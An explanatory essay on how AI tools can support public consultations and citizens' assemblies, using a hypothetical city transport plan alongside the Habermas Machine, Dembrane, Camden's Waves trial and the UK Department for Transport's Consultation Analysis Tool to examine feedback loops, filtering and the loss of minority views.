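# How AI Can Support Public Deliberation through Feedback Loops and Preliminary Filtering

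## Where AI enters a public deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons, and may change their minds, before a collective decision. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes participants as moral equals who give each other reasons, look at evidence and stay open to changing their minds (*Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, 2025). Unlike an election or an opinion poll, which counts the views people bring with them, deliberation gives people a chance to examine those views first.

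Two ways of involving the public matter most here. In a consultation, a public body invites comments from anyone. In a citizens' assembly, a group of residents, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, studies an issue and makes recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ranks consultation as the middle level of participation, between information and engagement. The *Introduction* to the OECD's report on AI and citizen participation defines consultation as also requiring the government to report back on the outcome. At the highest level, engagement, citizens help set the agenda and shape the options, although public authorities often keep the final decision.

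Both formats produce a great deal of text, which language models can process quickly. These AI systems are trained on text and can summarise, classify and write it. A later chapter of the same report, the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the tools into nine types, including translation, transcription, moderation, facilitation and the analysis of large volumes of comments.

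### Why scale is hard

Suppose a hypothetical city of 400,000 people has published a transport plan. Its consultation brings in 20,000 comments, and a lottery picks 50 residents for an assembly that will advise the council. Giving each assembly member three minutes to speak would take two and a half hours, while giving everyone who sent a comment the same time would take 1,000 hours.

Public consultations can be very large. The French Grand Débat of 2019 gathered 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. Assemblies are much smaller, typically 50 to 200 people according to *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). The paper also describes the opposite problem in open comment periods, where masses of people take part but don't respond to each other, and agencies struggle to extract much from the many near-duplicate comments.

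Fishkin calls the underlying problem a trilemma. A democracy wants participation (as many people as possible take part), political equality (each voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think the issue through). Familiar institutions that secure two of these tend to lose the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give an example of each loss in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, and all three could occur in the invented city. A referendum on the transport plan would combine participation with equality, but a voter with one ballot among a few hundred thousand has little reason to read the timetables. An open online forum could combine participation with deliberation, but people with spare time or an association behind them would write most of the posts. A structured exercise such as Fishkin's Deliberative Poll, which brings a random sample together for organised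 discussion, gives its members an equal voice and time to think but leaves out nearly everyone else.

The trilemma is based on how existing institutions behave, not on a mathematical proof, so new technology might ease it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls AI a "partial but meaningful solution" to the loss of depth as more people take part, and lists the risks as biased synthesis, opaque processes and private control of the infrastructure.

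How much the city loses by listening to only 50 people depends on what it wants to learn. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, points out that the precision of a random sample depends mainly on sample size and hardly on population size. The 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 1/√n, or 14 percentage points for 50 people and 4.5 for 500, whether the city has 400,000 inhabitants or four million. A sample of 50 can also miss small groups entirely. If night-shift workers make up 1% of residents, the chance that a simple random draw of 50 includes none of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The assembly may well discuss the bus network without anyone who needs a bus at four in the morning, even though some of the 20,000 comments ask for one.

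So the city has good reason to combine the two formats, but someone then has to summarize 20,000 comments for 50 people who have only a few weekends. How this is done affects the assembly's authority. Fishkin's case for heeding a random sample rests on the inference that its conclusions are the ones the population would reach if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions, which include good information and the relevant arguments. The summary of the comments is part of those conditions, so a bad summary weakens the inference even if the sample was perfectly random.

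### One transport plan in six steps

McKinney, cited in *Agora* (2026), identifies eleven possible uses for AI over the course of a citizens' assembly alone. Most of them fit within six steps: collecting, filtering, synthesis, discussion, ratification and decision. Suppose that 60 of the 20,000 comments come from hospital porters, cleaners and bakers who want a night bus.

When a city collects comments, AI can help a wider range of people take part by translating, transcribing speech, answering questions about the plan or helping residents phrase complaints. In 2019, the Swiss city of Lugano used an IBM tool to collect and analyse around 2,500 statements, including spoken ones, in a consultation on self-driving vehicles. A resident who dictates her comment in Portuguese can correct the transcript if the website shows it to her before she submits it, but she may be unable to check the machine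 translation into the city's language.

Next, a preliminary filter removes, merges, groups or ranks contributions before deliberation. Contributions are the opinions, comments, proposals and critiques that participants submit. The city's software deletes spam, merges 6,000 copies of a campaign letter and sorts the rest under 40 themes, which are labels for recurring ideas. It may put the night-bus comments under "bus frequency" with 3,000 others, or in a leftover category that nobody reads. If the comments should have reached the assembly but don't, that is a wrongful exclusion. Only city staff can correct it at this point, unless the city publishes the sorting and lets residents object.

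Filters of this kind are much older than software. Fishkin recounts that in Athens in the fourth century BC, the Assembly could consider only proposals that the Council of 500, a body of citizens drawn by lot, had already approved. The invented city instead leaves most of the filtering to a classifier. Some designers keep people more involved. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes an online platform where software flags contributions that it estimates to be toxic, and human supervisors decide whether and how to intervene.

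The next step produces a synthesis, a text meant to represent many contributions, such as a ten-page briefing on the 40 themes or a draft statement of what residents agree on. Here the city can set up a feedback loop, in which people correct an AI output and then see a revised version. For example, the city sends the draft to everyone who commented, and a porter replies that "bus frequency" misses the point because no bus runs between midnight and five. The software then generates a second draft from the original comments and the critiques, and residents see that one too. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, uses this kind of loop.

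Germany's Forum Against Fakes, a 2024 process on disinformation, worked similarly, except that an assembly wrote the draft instead of an AI. According to the OECD, the assembly's 120 members, chosen by lot, drafted recommendations, and a much larger online public gave feedback on them and later voted on the final version. Nearly 424,000 people took part in total.

The 50 residents then meet to talk. The usual advice is to split them into groups of six to eight, so the city needs seven or eight tables, each with a facilitator. AI can transcribe the discussion, allocate speaking time or suggest an aspect that nobody has raised. In 2021 an automated facilitator allocated speaking time among 514 Chileans who discussed pensions and health care online for three days. Members have a good deal of control at this step because they can ignore a prompt, ask for the original comments behind a theme or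 invite a hospital porter to speak, though they cannot easily ask about a theme they have never heard of.

Ratification is a vote or explicit approval by which participants adopt a text as their own. AI can set versions side by side and show which amendments the final wording contains. It can also predict how each person would rank the drafts, as the Habermas Machine does to choose which draft to show. These predictions do not replace the participants' approval. In the city, the 50 members vote on each clause and can strike out anything they dislike. The 20,000 commenters can do neither unless the city gives them a vote too.

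In the last stage, the council makes the decision. Councillors make advisory use of the assembly's text if they read it and remain free to reject the night bus. Use is binding when an output settles the decision or obliges the authority to act, as it would if the council had promised in advance to fund the assembly's top five projects. Fishkin's Deliberative Poll is advisory. Democracy Journal's *Can we deliberate please* presents it as a signal to parliaments, not a substitute for them. The Athenian *nomothetai*, a panel of citizens drawn by lot, had binding power because no decree of the Assembly became law without their majority.

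AI can do little to make a council act on what the public says. The literature the OECD reviews agrees that AI tools cannot repair the disconnect between participation and policy. The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* advises governments to organise participation processes only when there is room for them to influence decisions.

A formally advisory output can still be final in practice. The council does not have to follow the filter's 40 themes, but if nobody restores the night-bus comments the filter removed, the assembly will not discuss them.

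### A test of support against replacement

Many who write about AI and deliberation, including the OECD, want AI to support participants rather than replace them. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, McKinney and Chwalisz (2025) want technology to enhance the exchange between people, and *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), devotes a part to how AI can do so. Because so many people accept this aim, it does little to distinguish good designs from bad ones. A more useful test of whether AI supports people's judgement is whether they can see, change and reject each output before it takes effect. If the output takes effect first, AI has replaced someone's judgement at that step.

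The same filtering software can pass or fail this test depending on how the city uses it. Suppose it sorts residents' comments into 40 themes. The filter passes if each resident can look up the theme assigned to their comment and has two weeks to object, and if assembly members can open the residual pile. It fails if the assembly instead receives a two-page brief. In that second case, the city might still pass at ratification, because members vote freely on the text, even though the night bus disappeared from it weeks earlier. Judging the process as a whole can therefore hide a failure at a single step.

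When AI enters a deliberation matters a good deal, and practitioners seem to agree. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* regards AI analysis of a finished deliberation as relatively safe, but requires a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussion, where the effects may be irreversible. It also matters who can change the AI's output. If three officials can alter the themes it identifies and residents cannot, the software supports the officials, and the residents depend on them.

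### The supportive ideal in four principles

Enríquez and colleagues set out principles for how AI should support deliberation. The first is to preserve people's agency and autonomy, so AI should inform choices without making them, and should not hide options or push people toward a conclusion. AI should also encourage mutual respect, for example by flagging an offensive phrase and suggesting another without removing the disagreement. For equality and inclusiveness, they call for translation, plain language, and limits on any individual, bot or elite group that would dominate. Finally, AI should support active citizenship without replacing it, because the benefits of deliberation, such as empathy and reconsidered preferences, come from people's own engagement. For the same reason, they would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions.

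They explain why more familiar standards are inadequate. Transparency is not enough, because a system could disclose exactly how it works and still manipulate people. Efficiency is a poor goal because understanding an opponent takes time, so AI should speed up access to information without rushing people's thinking. User satisfaction may even be misleading, since people often prefer being validated to being challenged.

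This ideal is stricter in one respect than the test of whether residents can see, alter and reject what the AI produces. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement, which they think risks substitution. They would accept a ranking that shows support for a night bus among both drivers and cyclists, but a machine-written "residents agree that..." would worry them. The test allows such a statement as long as residents can rewrite it or vote it down.

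Clustering and summarising seem to involve more judgement than Enríquez and colleagues allow. They hold that neither task requires AI to render judgements on participants' behalf, but software that files "no bus at 4 a.m." under "bus frequency" has treated two different complaints as one, and the assembly will then work from that grouping. They do recognise the danger, citing research in which model-written summaries underrepresented minority views, and they recommend human validation, several options instead of a single recommendation, and AI assistance that people can decline. They also call their position normative, because they read the evidence as showing that components can work in carefully designed settings, but not yet that they work reliably across deployments.

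### Where the views part

How much AI should do in this process depends largely on four questions. The first is whether reviewers catch errors, because the right to alter a draft helps the porters only if somebody notices that the night bus is missing. The second is what sorting and summarising leave out. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis, a group in Thailand that gathers public input on constitutional reform, chose not to let AI summarise discussions because it believes that summaries favour the majority. A defender of filters can reply that 50 people without one will read a few hundred comments and miss the rest. The third question is what the public can inspect and contest, including whether a baker can find out where her comment went and whether an outsider can check the sorting. The fourth is whether residents accept a result that software helped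 to produce, and whether the council then acts on it.

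## The case for letting AI draft and participants revise

Supporters of AI drafting argue that a text belongs to the participants if they can criticise the draft, rank it against alternatives and approve the final wording, even though a language model wrote the first version. Committee reports are treated the same way. One member usually writes the first draft, but once the others have objected to parts of it, somebody has revised it and the committee has voted, nobody regards it as the drafter's private opinion. Tessler and colleagues describe an AI mediator's role as combining individual viewpoints into statements of common ground, which then go to the parties for approval.

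Part of the argument is practical. A capable person can merge five opinions into a fair paragraph, but Tessler and colleagues think no human could do it with twenty, a hundred or a thousand. Twenty seems manageable for a patient clerk, but the 20,000 comments on the invented city's transport plan do not.

Supporters also argue that AI mediation makes participation more equal. In the design that Tessler and colleagues studied, participants write separately to the mediator and never speak to each other, an arrangement known as caucus mediation. A hospital porter who would keep quiet in a room of confident speakers gets the same space as everyone else, and nobody has to put their name to an unpopular view. However, strangers have less chance to build trust or empathy. Critics who think consensus is the wrong aim would reject the design whatever its results, but people who want a joint text can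 judge it by how well the feedback loop works.

### Inside the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. In the published experiments, it worked with groups of up to five people on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member first writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model, called the generative model, reads all the paragraphs and writes many candidate group statements, for example 32. A second model, the reward model, uses each member's paragraph to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. Five people and 32 candidates require 160 predictions. The software turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking, combines the rankings by a voting rule, and returns the winner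 or the top few.

Up to this point nobody in the group has voted, and the simulated election only decides which statements people see. The participants then rank those statements themselves. The one with the best combined ranking goes back to the group, and each member writes a critique of it. The generative model uses these critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised candidates, which go through another simulated election. Participants rank the new statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one, so the group can still reject the revision if they think it is worse. One question took about 15 minutes. The cycle could be repeated, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques.

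The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. If a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C, A wins. Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A places above C. A also places above B, because A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, while the only chain from B to A runs through C and has a strength of 5.

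Using rankings instead of scores is a deliberate choice. Bakker and colleagues built a predecessor in 2022 that combined predicted levels of agreement, and the two approaches can produce different winners. Suppose four people give statement A 6 points out of 10 and statement B 5, while a fifth gives A 0 and B 10. B wins on points by 30 to 24, but A wins on rankings by 4 to 1. A rule based only on the least satisfied person would also choose B, because B's lowest score is 5 and A's is 0.

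Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because adding up points assumes that one person's enthusiasm is comparable with another's and may reward people who exaggerate. But a ranking doesn't show how much the fifth person dislikes A. Designers can adjust the rule to give minorities more weight, so the choice of rule is partly political.

### When the model guesses wrong

Five residents of the invented city are trying to agree on a statement about buses. Statement A asks for more daytime services, B puts a night bus first, and C wants lower fares before any new service. The reward model correctly predicts the preferences of four of the five residents.

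| Resident | Predicted ranking | Real ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| 2 | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > A > C | B > A > C |
| 4 | B > C > A | B > C > A |
| 5 | A > C > B | B > A > C |

On the predicted rankings, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so A wins. The fifth resident is a baker who wrote three sentences about fares and crowded mornings and only one about starting work at four, but she puts the night bus first. With her real ranking, B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 5 to 0.

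The residents can correct this error directly only if the software shows them B alongside A, so that their own votes decide between the two. If they see only A, the baker may ask for a night bus in her critique and the next drafts may include one, but residents 3, 4 and 5 cannot know that they were already a majority. In the experiments, participants ranked several statements, which offers some protection, but they still would not have seen a good candidate that finished twentieth in the simulated election.

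Such mistakes are most likely to change the result when the group is closely divided, which is also when a mediator would be most useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the model guesses each person's preference between A and B correctly 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent. In a group of five, it would predict the majority correctly about 94% of the time if all five prefer B, 85% if four do, and 65% if three do.

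Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and for people unlike those in the training data. In the invented city, the resident who dictated her comment in Portuguese is more likely to get a wrong ranking than the retired lawyer who sent two polished pages.

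They suggest that the software could show people its predictions and let them correct any that are wrong, present a clarifying question when its predictions of someone's preferences are uncertain, or account for that uncertainty when it combines the rankings. These remedies would probably have caught the baker's case. But if none of the 32 candidates mentioned a night bus, they would not help, and a written critique would be the only way to introduce the idea. The Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

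### Results from small groups

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024). Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. The AI also produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Those mediators were people playing the role in an experiment, so the study doesn't show how the software would compare with a facilitator who has spent weeks with a city's assembly.

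The critique round is better evidence than the comparison with humans that revision makes a text the participants' own. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first versions. Tessler and colleagues report that this improvement remained after they controlled for the extra time and effort participants had put in, which could by itself have made people prefer the second draft. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high level of endorsement, which suggests that fluent writing alone would not have been enough.

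Groups were less divided after the process than before. The team repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample and again found that groups' views converged on certain topics. In surveys, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome.

The results on minority views are harder to interpret. The researchers used text embeddings, which represent a passage's meaning as numbers, to estimate how much different opinions had influenced a statement. In the first drafts, majority and minority opinions had influence in proportion to how many people held them. In a group split four to one, the lone dissenter would have about a fifth of the influence. After the critiques, minority views tended to have more than their proportional share. This may be because satisfied people have little to add to a draft while unhappy people explain themselves at length, but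 that is a guess.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, highlights a different result, that support tended to increase more for majority positions than for minority ones. The two findings are compatible, because one is about the content of the statement and the other is about what people thought afterwards. The invented city's porters could get a sentence about night buses into the statement while the group moved towards the majority's plan. This convergence could come from good arguments or from subtle pressure to conform, but two findings count against pressure. Participants almost never reported an unwanted push towards a particular view, and the researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs.

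Sharoff dates the experiments to April and May 2023. They used Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had introduced a year earlier. Sharoff describes the whole sample as representative of UK residents, but Tessler and colleagues, who ran the study, report training the system on a convenience sample of 2,110 people in which over-65s were underrepresented. They used the representative sample as a separate check.

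Current models are far more capable, and a developer could now build a similar system by prompting an ordinary chatbot, but it could perform better or worse than the 2023 system did. The small Chinchilla reward model predicted people's preferences better than a much larger, then state-of-the-art model that had no special training for the task. Its advantage came from data on how real people had ranked statements, which a newer chatbot does not automatically have.

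Group size is a bigger gap in the evidence. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a system seeking a very large group's endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and that checking a summary of 1,000 opinions is already difficult. They suggest building the text in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This would produce 111 statements that people could inspect.

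The layers have mixed effects for a small minority. If ten of the thousand residents work nights and each sits at a different table, the night bus could be left out when a table drafts its statement, when the tables merge, or when the clusters merge. But a resident could find out where this happened by comparing the layers. Tessler and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal that still needs testing in real settings.

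### Correcting a text or retraining a model

In the Habermas Machine, participants' critiques went into the next draft, which the same people then read and ranked. Their feedback also had effects beyond their own group, because the researchers used it as training data. They fine-tuned (further trained) the reward model on participants' rankings and the generative model on statements that participants rated as high quality.

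For the person giving feedback, revising a draft is very different from retraining the model. A porter who objects that no bus runs between midnight and five can read the next draft and see whether it has improved. If the supplier later retrains the model on her rankings, this will affect drafts for other people, perhaps in another city the following year. She cannot check what the model learned from her, and residents there cannot object to it before it shapes their draft.

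Retraining made the old reward model so accurate, but it also carries the habits of past participants into new groups. A model that has learned from few people over 65 may misjudge what they want, and correcting one statement on pensions will not fix that. Training on approval is also risky because people may approve a statement either because it represents them well or because it is too vague to oppose, and a ranking does not distinguish between the two.

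Some corrections fall between the two. If the software shows the baker its prediction that she will rank A first, and she moves B to the top, she changes the current election but not the model. This fixes the error in the example and requires no data from her outside the process she signed up for.

A city that buys such a system should therefore ask separately for permission to use people's comments in the current draft and permission to train future models on them. Residents should be able to see, change and reject an output before it takes effect. Using comments in the draft can meet that test, but retraining can't meet it through the same feedback loop, because it affects people who may not have joined yet. Someone has to evaluate the retrained model before the next group uses it.

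### Checking the analysis while people are still in the room

In a simpler loop, participants correct an account of what they said but don't have to agree on a statement. Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, sells a tool for this. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a post on a public consultation blog, participants scan a QR code, talk in small groups and record the conversation on their own phones. The software transcribes the recordings, identifies themes across them and can produce an analysis before anyone leaves. Participants then discuss, challenge and refine the analysis.

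Participants can check an AI draft while they still remember what they meant an hour earlier. If the analysis files a complaint about night shifts under "bus frequency", the person who made it can point out the mistake in front of others who heard the complaint. Few people would spot the same mistake in a report that arrived six weeks later. Participants are also better able to judge whether the software has represented their views accurately than to predict whether a compromise will work.

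The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, with about 20,000 conversations and 6,000 hours of recordings. That is roughly seven conversations per project and 18 minutes per conversation, so the typical use seems to be a single event with a few tables. It has worked with cities including Amsterdam and Vienna, and supported a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg. The figures indicate demand for the tool, but they do not show how often participants correct the analysis or how good the corrected version is. Participants at the end of a long session may also accept whatever appears on the screen, and this over-trust affects every feedback loop of this kind.

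Consultation Guru welcomes the tool but points out that a more accurate analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative. It argues that such methods are more promising for setting an agenda or exploring options than for making hard final choices, where people with very specific interests need to be able to take part.

### Camden's four waves

A panel can reach people outside it by sending its findings to a much larger public and bringing the responses back. Waves, a participation model led by the British think tank Demos with funding from Google.org, starts with an open question to the public, then sends out the panel's findings once, between two rounds of panel discussion. The London borough of Camden was the first council to try it, from September 2025 to March 2026. The subject was adult social care, the support that adults may need because of age, illness or disability.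 Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives the final account of the process.

| Phase | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,200 residents | Say what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care | 2,235 priorities in 10 themes |
| 2 | A panel of 41 | Hear from experts, rank the themes, propose actions | A ranking and 71 proposed actions |
| 3 | Over 550 residents, plus voluntary groups | Read a summary and say what the panel should consider | Questions for the panel |
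| 4 | 30 of the 41 panel members | Draft, revise and vote on expectations | Expectations for five parts of the care system |

The panel ranked choice and control first among the themes, followed by affordable and fairly funded care. Its final text set out what residents expect of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Members had agreed that 73% support would count as consensus, and each of the five areas received between 83% and 97%, or 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted. In a survey, 93% said the outcomes fairly reflected their discussions. This is close to what supporters of participant revision hope for, because people drafted, amended and approved the text, and most of them recognised it as their own.

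AI played a much smaller part in Camden's project than the launch suggested. Camden Council (2025) announced that the project would "use the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a say. In phases 1 and 3, residents used Remesh, a survey platform that shows people a sample of each other's answers and predicts how they would vote on the rest, much as a reward model does. The council decided not to use those predictions because it had not resolved technical queries with the provider. The AI analysis in PSi, an audio discussion platform, needed manual checking. Few people used KnowMore, a generative AI tool that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. The council went back to Zoom for the final phase.

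Camden is therefore evidence for alternating between a large public and a small panel, with people doing most of the synthesis, but it provides little evidence on whether AI can write the drafts. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the companion report on the findings, states that the project team analysed the data and condensed the panel's 142 proposed actions to 71 by removing repetition. Council staff also wrote the descriptions of the ten themes.

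There is one sign that sending the findings back out improved them. None of the ten themes from the first phase was about prevention. In phase 3, voluntary organisations said that prevention and early support were getting too little attention, and residents also raised the subject. In its final text, the panel expects individuals to take preventive action on their health and the council to offer advice on prevention. The reports do not trace this wording to particular comments, so the panel may have added it independently, but the sequence is what one would expect if the feedback loop worked.

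The feedback loop was less effective for safeguarding, the protection of adults from abuse and neglect. In phase 3, the loop gave a participant in the voluntary-sector sessions the chance to notice that people had talked about safety without clearly naming it. However, the council's cabinet paper, also titled *We Care* (Camden Council, 2026), reports that safeguarding still did not come through strongly in the results.

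Phase 3 was also a weaker check than it looks. Only 26% of its participants had taken part in phase 1. Applied to the 564 completed submissions, that is around 150 people, or about 12% of the original 1,200. The rest could react to the summary but had no earlier comments to compare it with. The survey also asked what the panel should consider next, not whether the summary was accurate. Phase 3 therefore worked more as a second consultation than as a correction of the first. A future version of Waves could do both by sending the draft themes to everyone from phase 1 and asking them whether and where the themes reflected their own comments.

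The panel's ranking of actions had a problem much like the hidden statement B in the bus example. PSi gave each participant only some of the 71 ideas to discuss in ten-minute rounds. After each round it dropped the ideas with the fewest votes, until four were left, so an idea could be dropped before most of its potential supporters had heard of it. The council describes the ranking of the actions as premature. It considers the ranking of the ten themes more reliable because a larger share of the panel discussed each theme.

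Demos also tried to save on facilitators, who account for a large part of the cost of deliberation when every table has one. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* compares discussions led by a trained facilitator with discussions that participants largely managed themselves, with software prompting people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants in the self-managed sessions felt that they had opportunities to contribute, and groups got better at managing themselves with practice. But these sessions had long silences, and one participant reported that two people at the table hardly spoke. Demos has not reached a conclusion about doing without facilitators.

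The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding the evaluation and staff time at the council and Demos. The trial reached many people whom consultations tend to miss, and 59% of those in phase 1 had never taken part in a council decision-making process. The cabinet paper attributes the numbers to active outreach and trusted community channels, and warns that technology alone does not guarantee scale. It asked the cabinet to note the findings, not to make a formal decision on them. It says the council still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to fully digital formats. Where the council does use deliberative technology, the paper says, it will look for tools that are customisable, open-source and tested with users where possible.

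## The case for letting AI sort contributions first

If officials in the invented city read all 20,000 comments themselves, they will pay less attention to comment 12,000 than to comment 12, and two officials who split the pile will label similar complaints differently. Supporters of AI sorting argue that software treats residents more equally because it labels every comment by the same standard, as long as people check the results.

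Human analysts also take shortcuts. The UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, and some attract hundreds of thousands of responses. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), researchers typically identify themes from a sample of responses, and departmental guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200. Some government bodies do not analyse every response to very large consultations.

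The argument for software is weaker if the software makes the same mistake every time. Suppose 60 residents ask for a night bus. A tired official who misreads one comment in ten will still pass on about 54 of the requests, while a classifier with no theme for night buses may misfile all 60. Consistent sorting helps residents only if the list of themes is right.

### What each filter takes away

Preliminary filters do four different jobs, and each can cost the assembly something different.

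| Filter | What it does | What the assembly can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes abuse, spam and irrelevant comments | The whole comment |
| Merging | Treats duplicates as one comment | The number of senders and anything they added |
| Grouping | Files comments under themes | The wording, and differences between comments with the same label |
| Ranking | Puts comments or themes in order | Whatever comes too low for anyone to reach |

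Removal is the most drastic form of filtering because an angry comment can also contain a good point. If a porter swears at the bus company for leaving her stranded at 3 a.m., removing the abuse may also remove her complaint. The Department for Transport's tool can instead flag irrelevant, incoherent or offensive responses for attention. Staff can also set it to look for useful material, such as personal experiences or the perspectives of disabled people.

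Merging similar contributions can lose what residents add to a campaign letter. Suppose 200 of the 6,000 residents who sent the letter added a paragraph of their own. If the software keeps one copy, it loses those paragraphs, but if it keeps all 6,000, the letter may dominate every count. A city can avoid both problems by analysing the campaign separately and keeping the additions.

Grouping and ranking leave the original comments in the database, so a mistake is easier to reverse if somebody notices it.

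### From comments to themes and back

The Department for Transport developed the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The tool uses Google's Gemini models. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reports that the department has rolled it out to cut processing times from months to hours.

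CAT first generates themes from the consultation questions, some background and all the responses. Several runs of a language model, each standing in for a separate analyst, read the responses in batches and propose themes. Each run gets the responses in a different random order, because a text's position can affect how well a model handles it. Further model calls merge overlapping proposals into one list and record a reason for each theme. The software also looks for rare themes that may still matter for policy, which the department calls golden insights. The night bus would be one, since 60 comments out of 20,000 is only 0.3%.

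People then review the list while reading a random sample of responses. They can reword, merge, split, drop or add themes. Users reported that this took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, with a range from 45 minutes to five hours.

A calculator helps reviewers decide how many responses to read. In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. Reading 120 responses should give reviewers 95% confidence that they have seen every theme at least once.

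This works well for common themes. The chance that a sample of 120 responses misses a theme found in 5% of them is 0.95^120, or about 0.2%. For the night bus, which appears in 0.3% of responses, the chance is 0.997^120, or about 70%. The city's reviewers would probably see no requests for a night bus, so they couldn't notice if the theme was missing from the list. The search for golden insights covers all 20,000 comments, so it is more likely than the human sample to pick up the porters' request. This is one of the strongest reasons to use the software. The reviewers could still drop the theme if they considered it unimportant.

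Once people have approved the list of themes, several models classify each response by theme, and a theme is assigned only if a majority of them agree. The department treats having people check these assignments as optional and prefers to spend staff time on the themes. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share of respondents who mention a theme does not show how common a view is among the public. Internal guidance encourages analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of an exact percentage.

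CAT also calculates a confidence interval for each theme's share by resampling the responses 1,000 times and measuring how much the share varies. The interval shows how much the share might differ in another comparable set of responses, but it doesn't account for possible labelling errors by the models.

Finally, analysts read responses again to choose quotations and write the report. The department estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. Most of the remaining cost is for people's work, including reviewing themes and writing the report.

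### How often CAT agrees with people

The Department for Transport makes clear that CAT's developers also evaluated it, so the evaluation was not independent. But they published their methods in unusual detail, along with several results less favourable than the headline figures.

The evaluation measures recall, the share of human-assigned themes that the software also found, and precision, the share of the software's themes that people agreed with. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. If a person labels a comment "night service" and "fares" and the software labels it only "fares", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

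In the blind tests, people and CAT analysed the same responses separately. In the live pilots, reviewers started with CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with.

| Measure | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's main themes that CAT found | 75% of 165 themes | 90% of 480 themes |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on all labels, including blanks | 93% | 98% |

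The blind tests are better evidence than the pilots. In the pilots, if CAT missed a theme that was also absent from the reviewers' sample, nobody would know, so it would not count as an error. Reviewers may also have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves, a risk the department acknowledges.

CAT missed 41 of the 165 themes in the blind tests, and its recall on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Half of the themes it proposed did not match any human theme. Some of these may have been mistakes, and others real ideas that people overlooked or thought too minor to list. Another language model did the matching, so the evaluation can't separate these explanations.

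The 93% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most themes do not apply to any given comment. Suppose a person and the software each choose two of the city's 40 themes for a comment, with none in common. They disagree on those four themes but agree that the other 36 do not apply, which gives 90% agreement.

A fairer standard for CAT is how often people agree with each other. The evaluation measures agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Across ten questions, CAT scored 0.56 with people, and people scored 0.52 with each other. However, most of the human labels came from crowd-workers recruited online. In the one blind comparison with two of the department's own researchers, the researchers scored 0.77 with each other and CAT scored only 0.60. This comparison covered just 50 responses, but it suggests that CAT may not yet match specialists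 who have agreed on how to apply the themes.

The team also used three questions, answered by about 1,200 people, to test whether CAT's accuracy varied by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or whether English was the respondent's main language. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was less than three percentage points higher for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents. It was about one point lower for people whose main language was not English, but this difference was not statistically significant. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups, but the evaluation found no evidence of this.

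This is reassuring about the people in the test, but they all came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and probably had better English and computer skills than many people who respond to a consultation. Only 11 were 70 or over, and only seven had no formal qualifications. The test also covered only the assignment of themes, not whether CAT was equally good at finding themes that matter to different groups.

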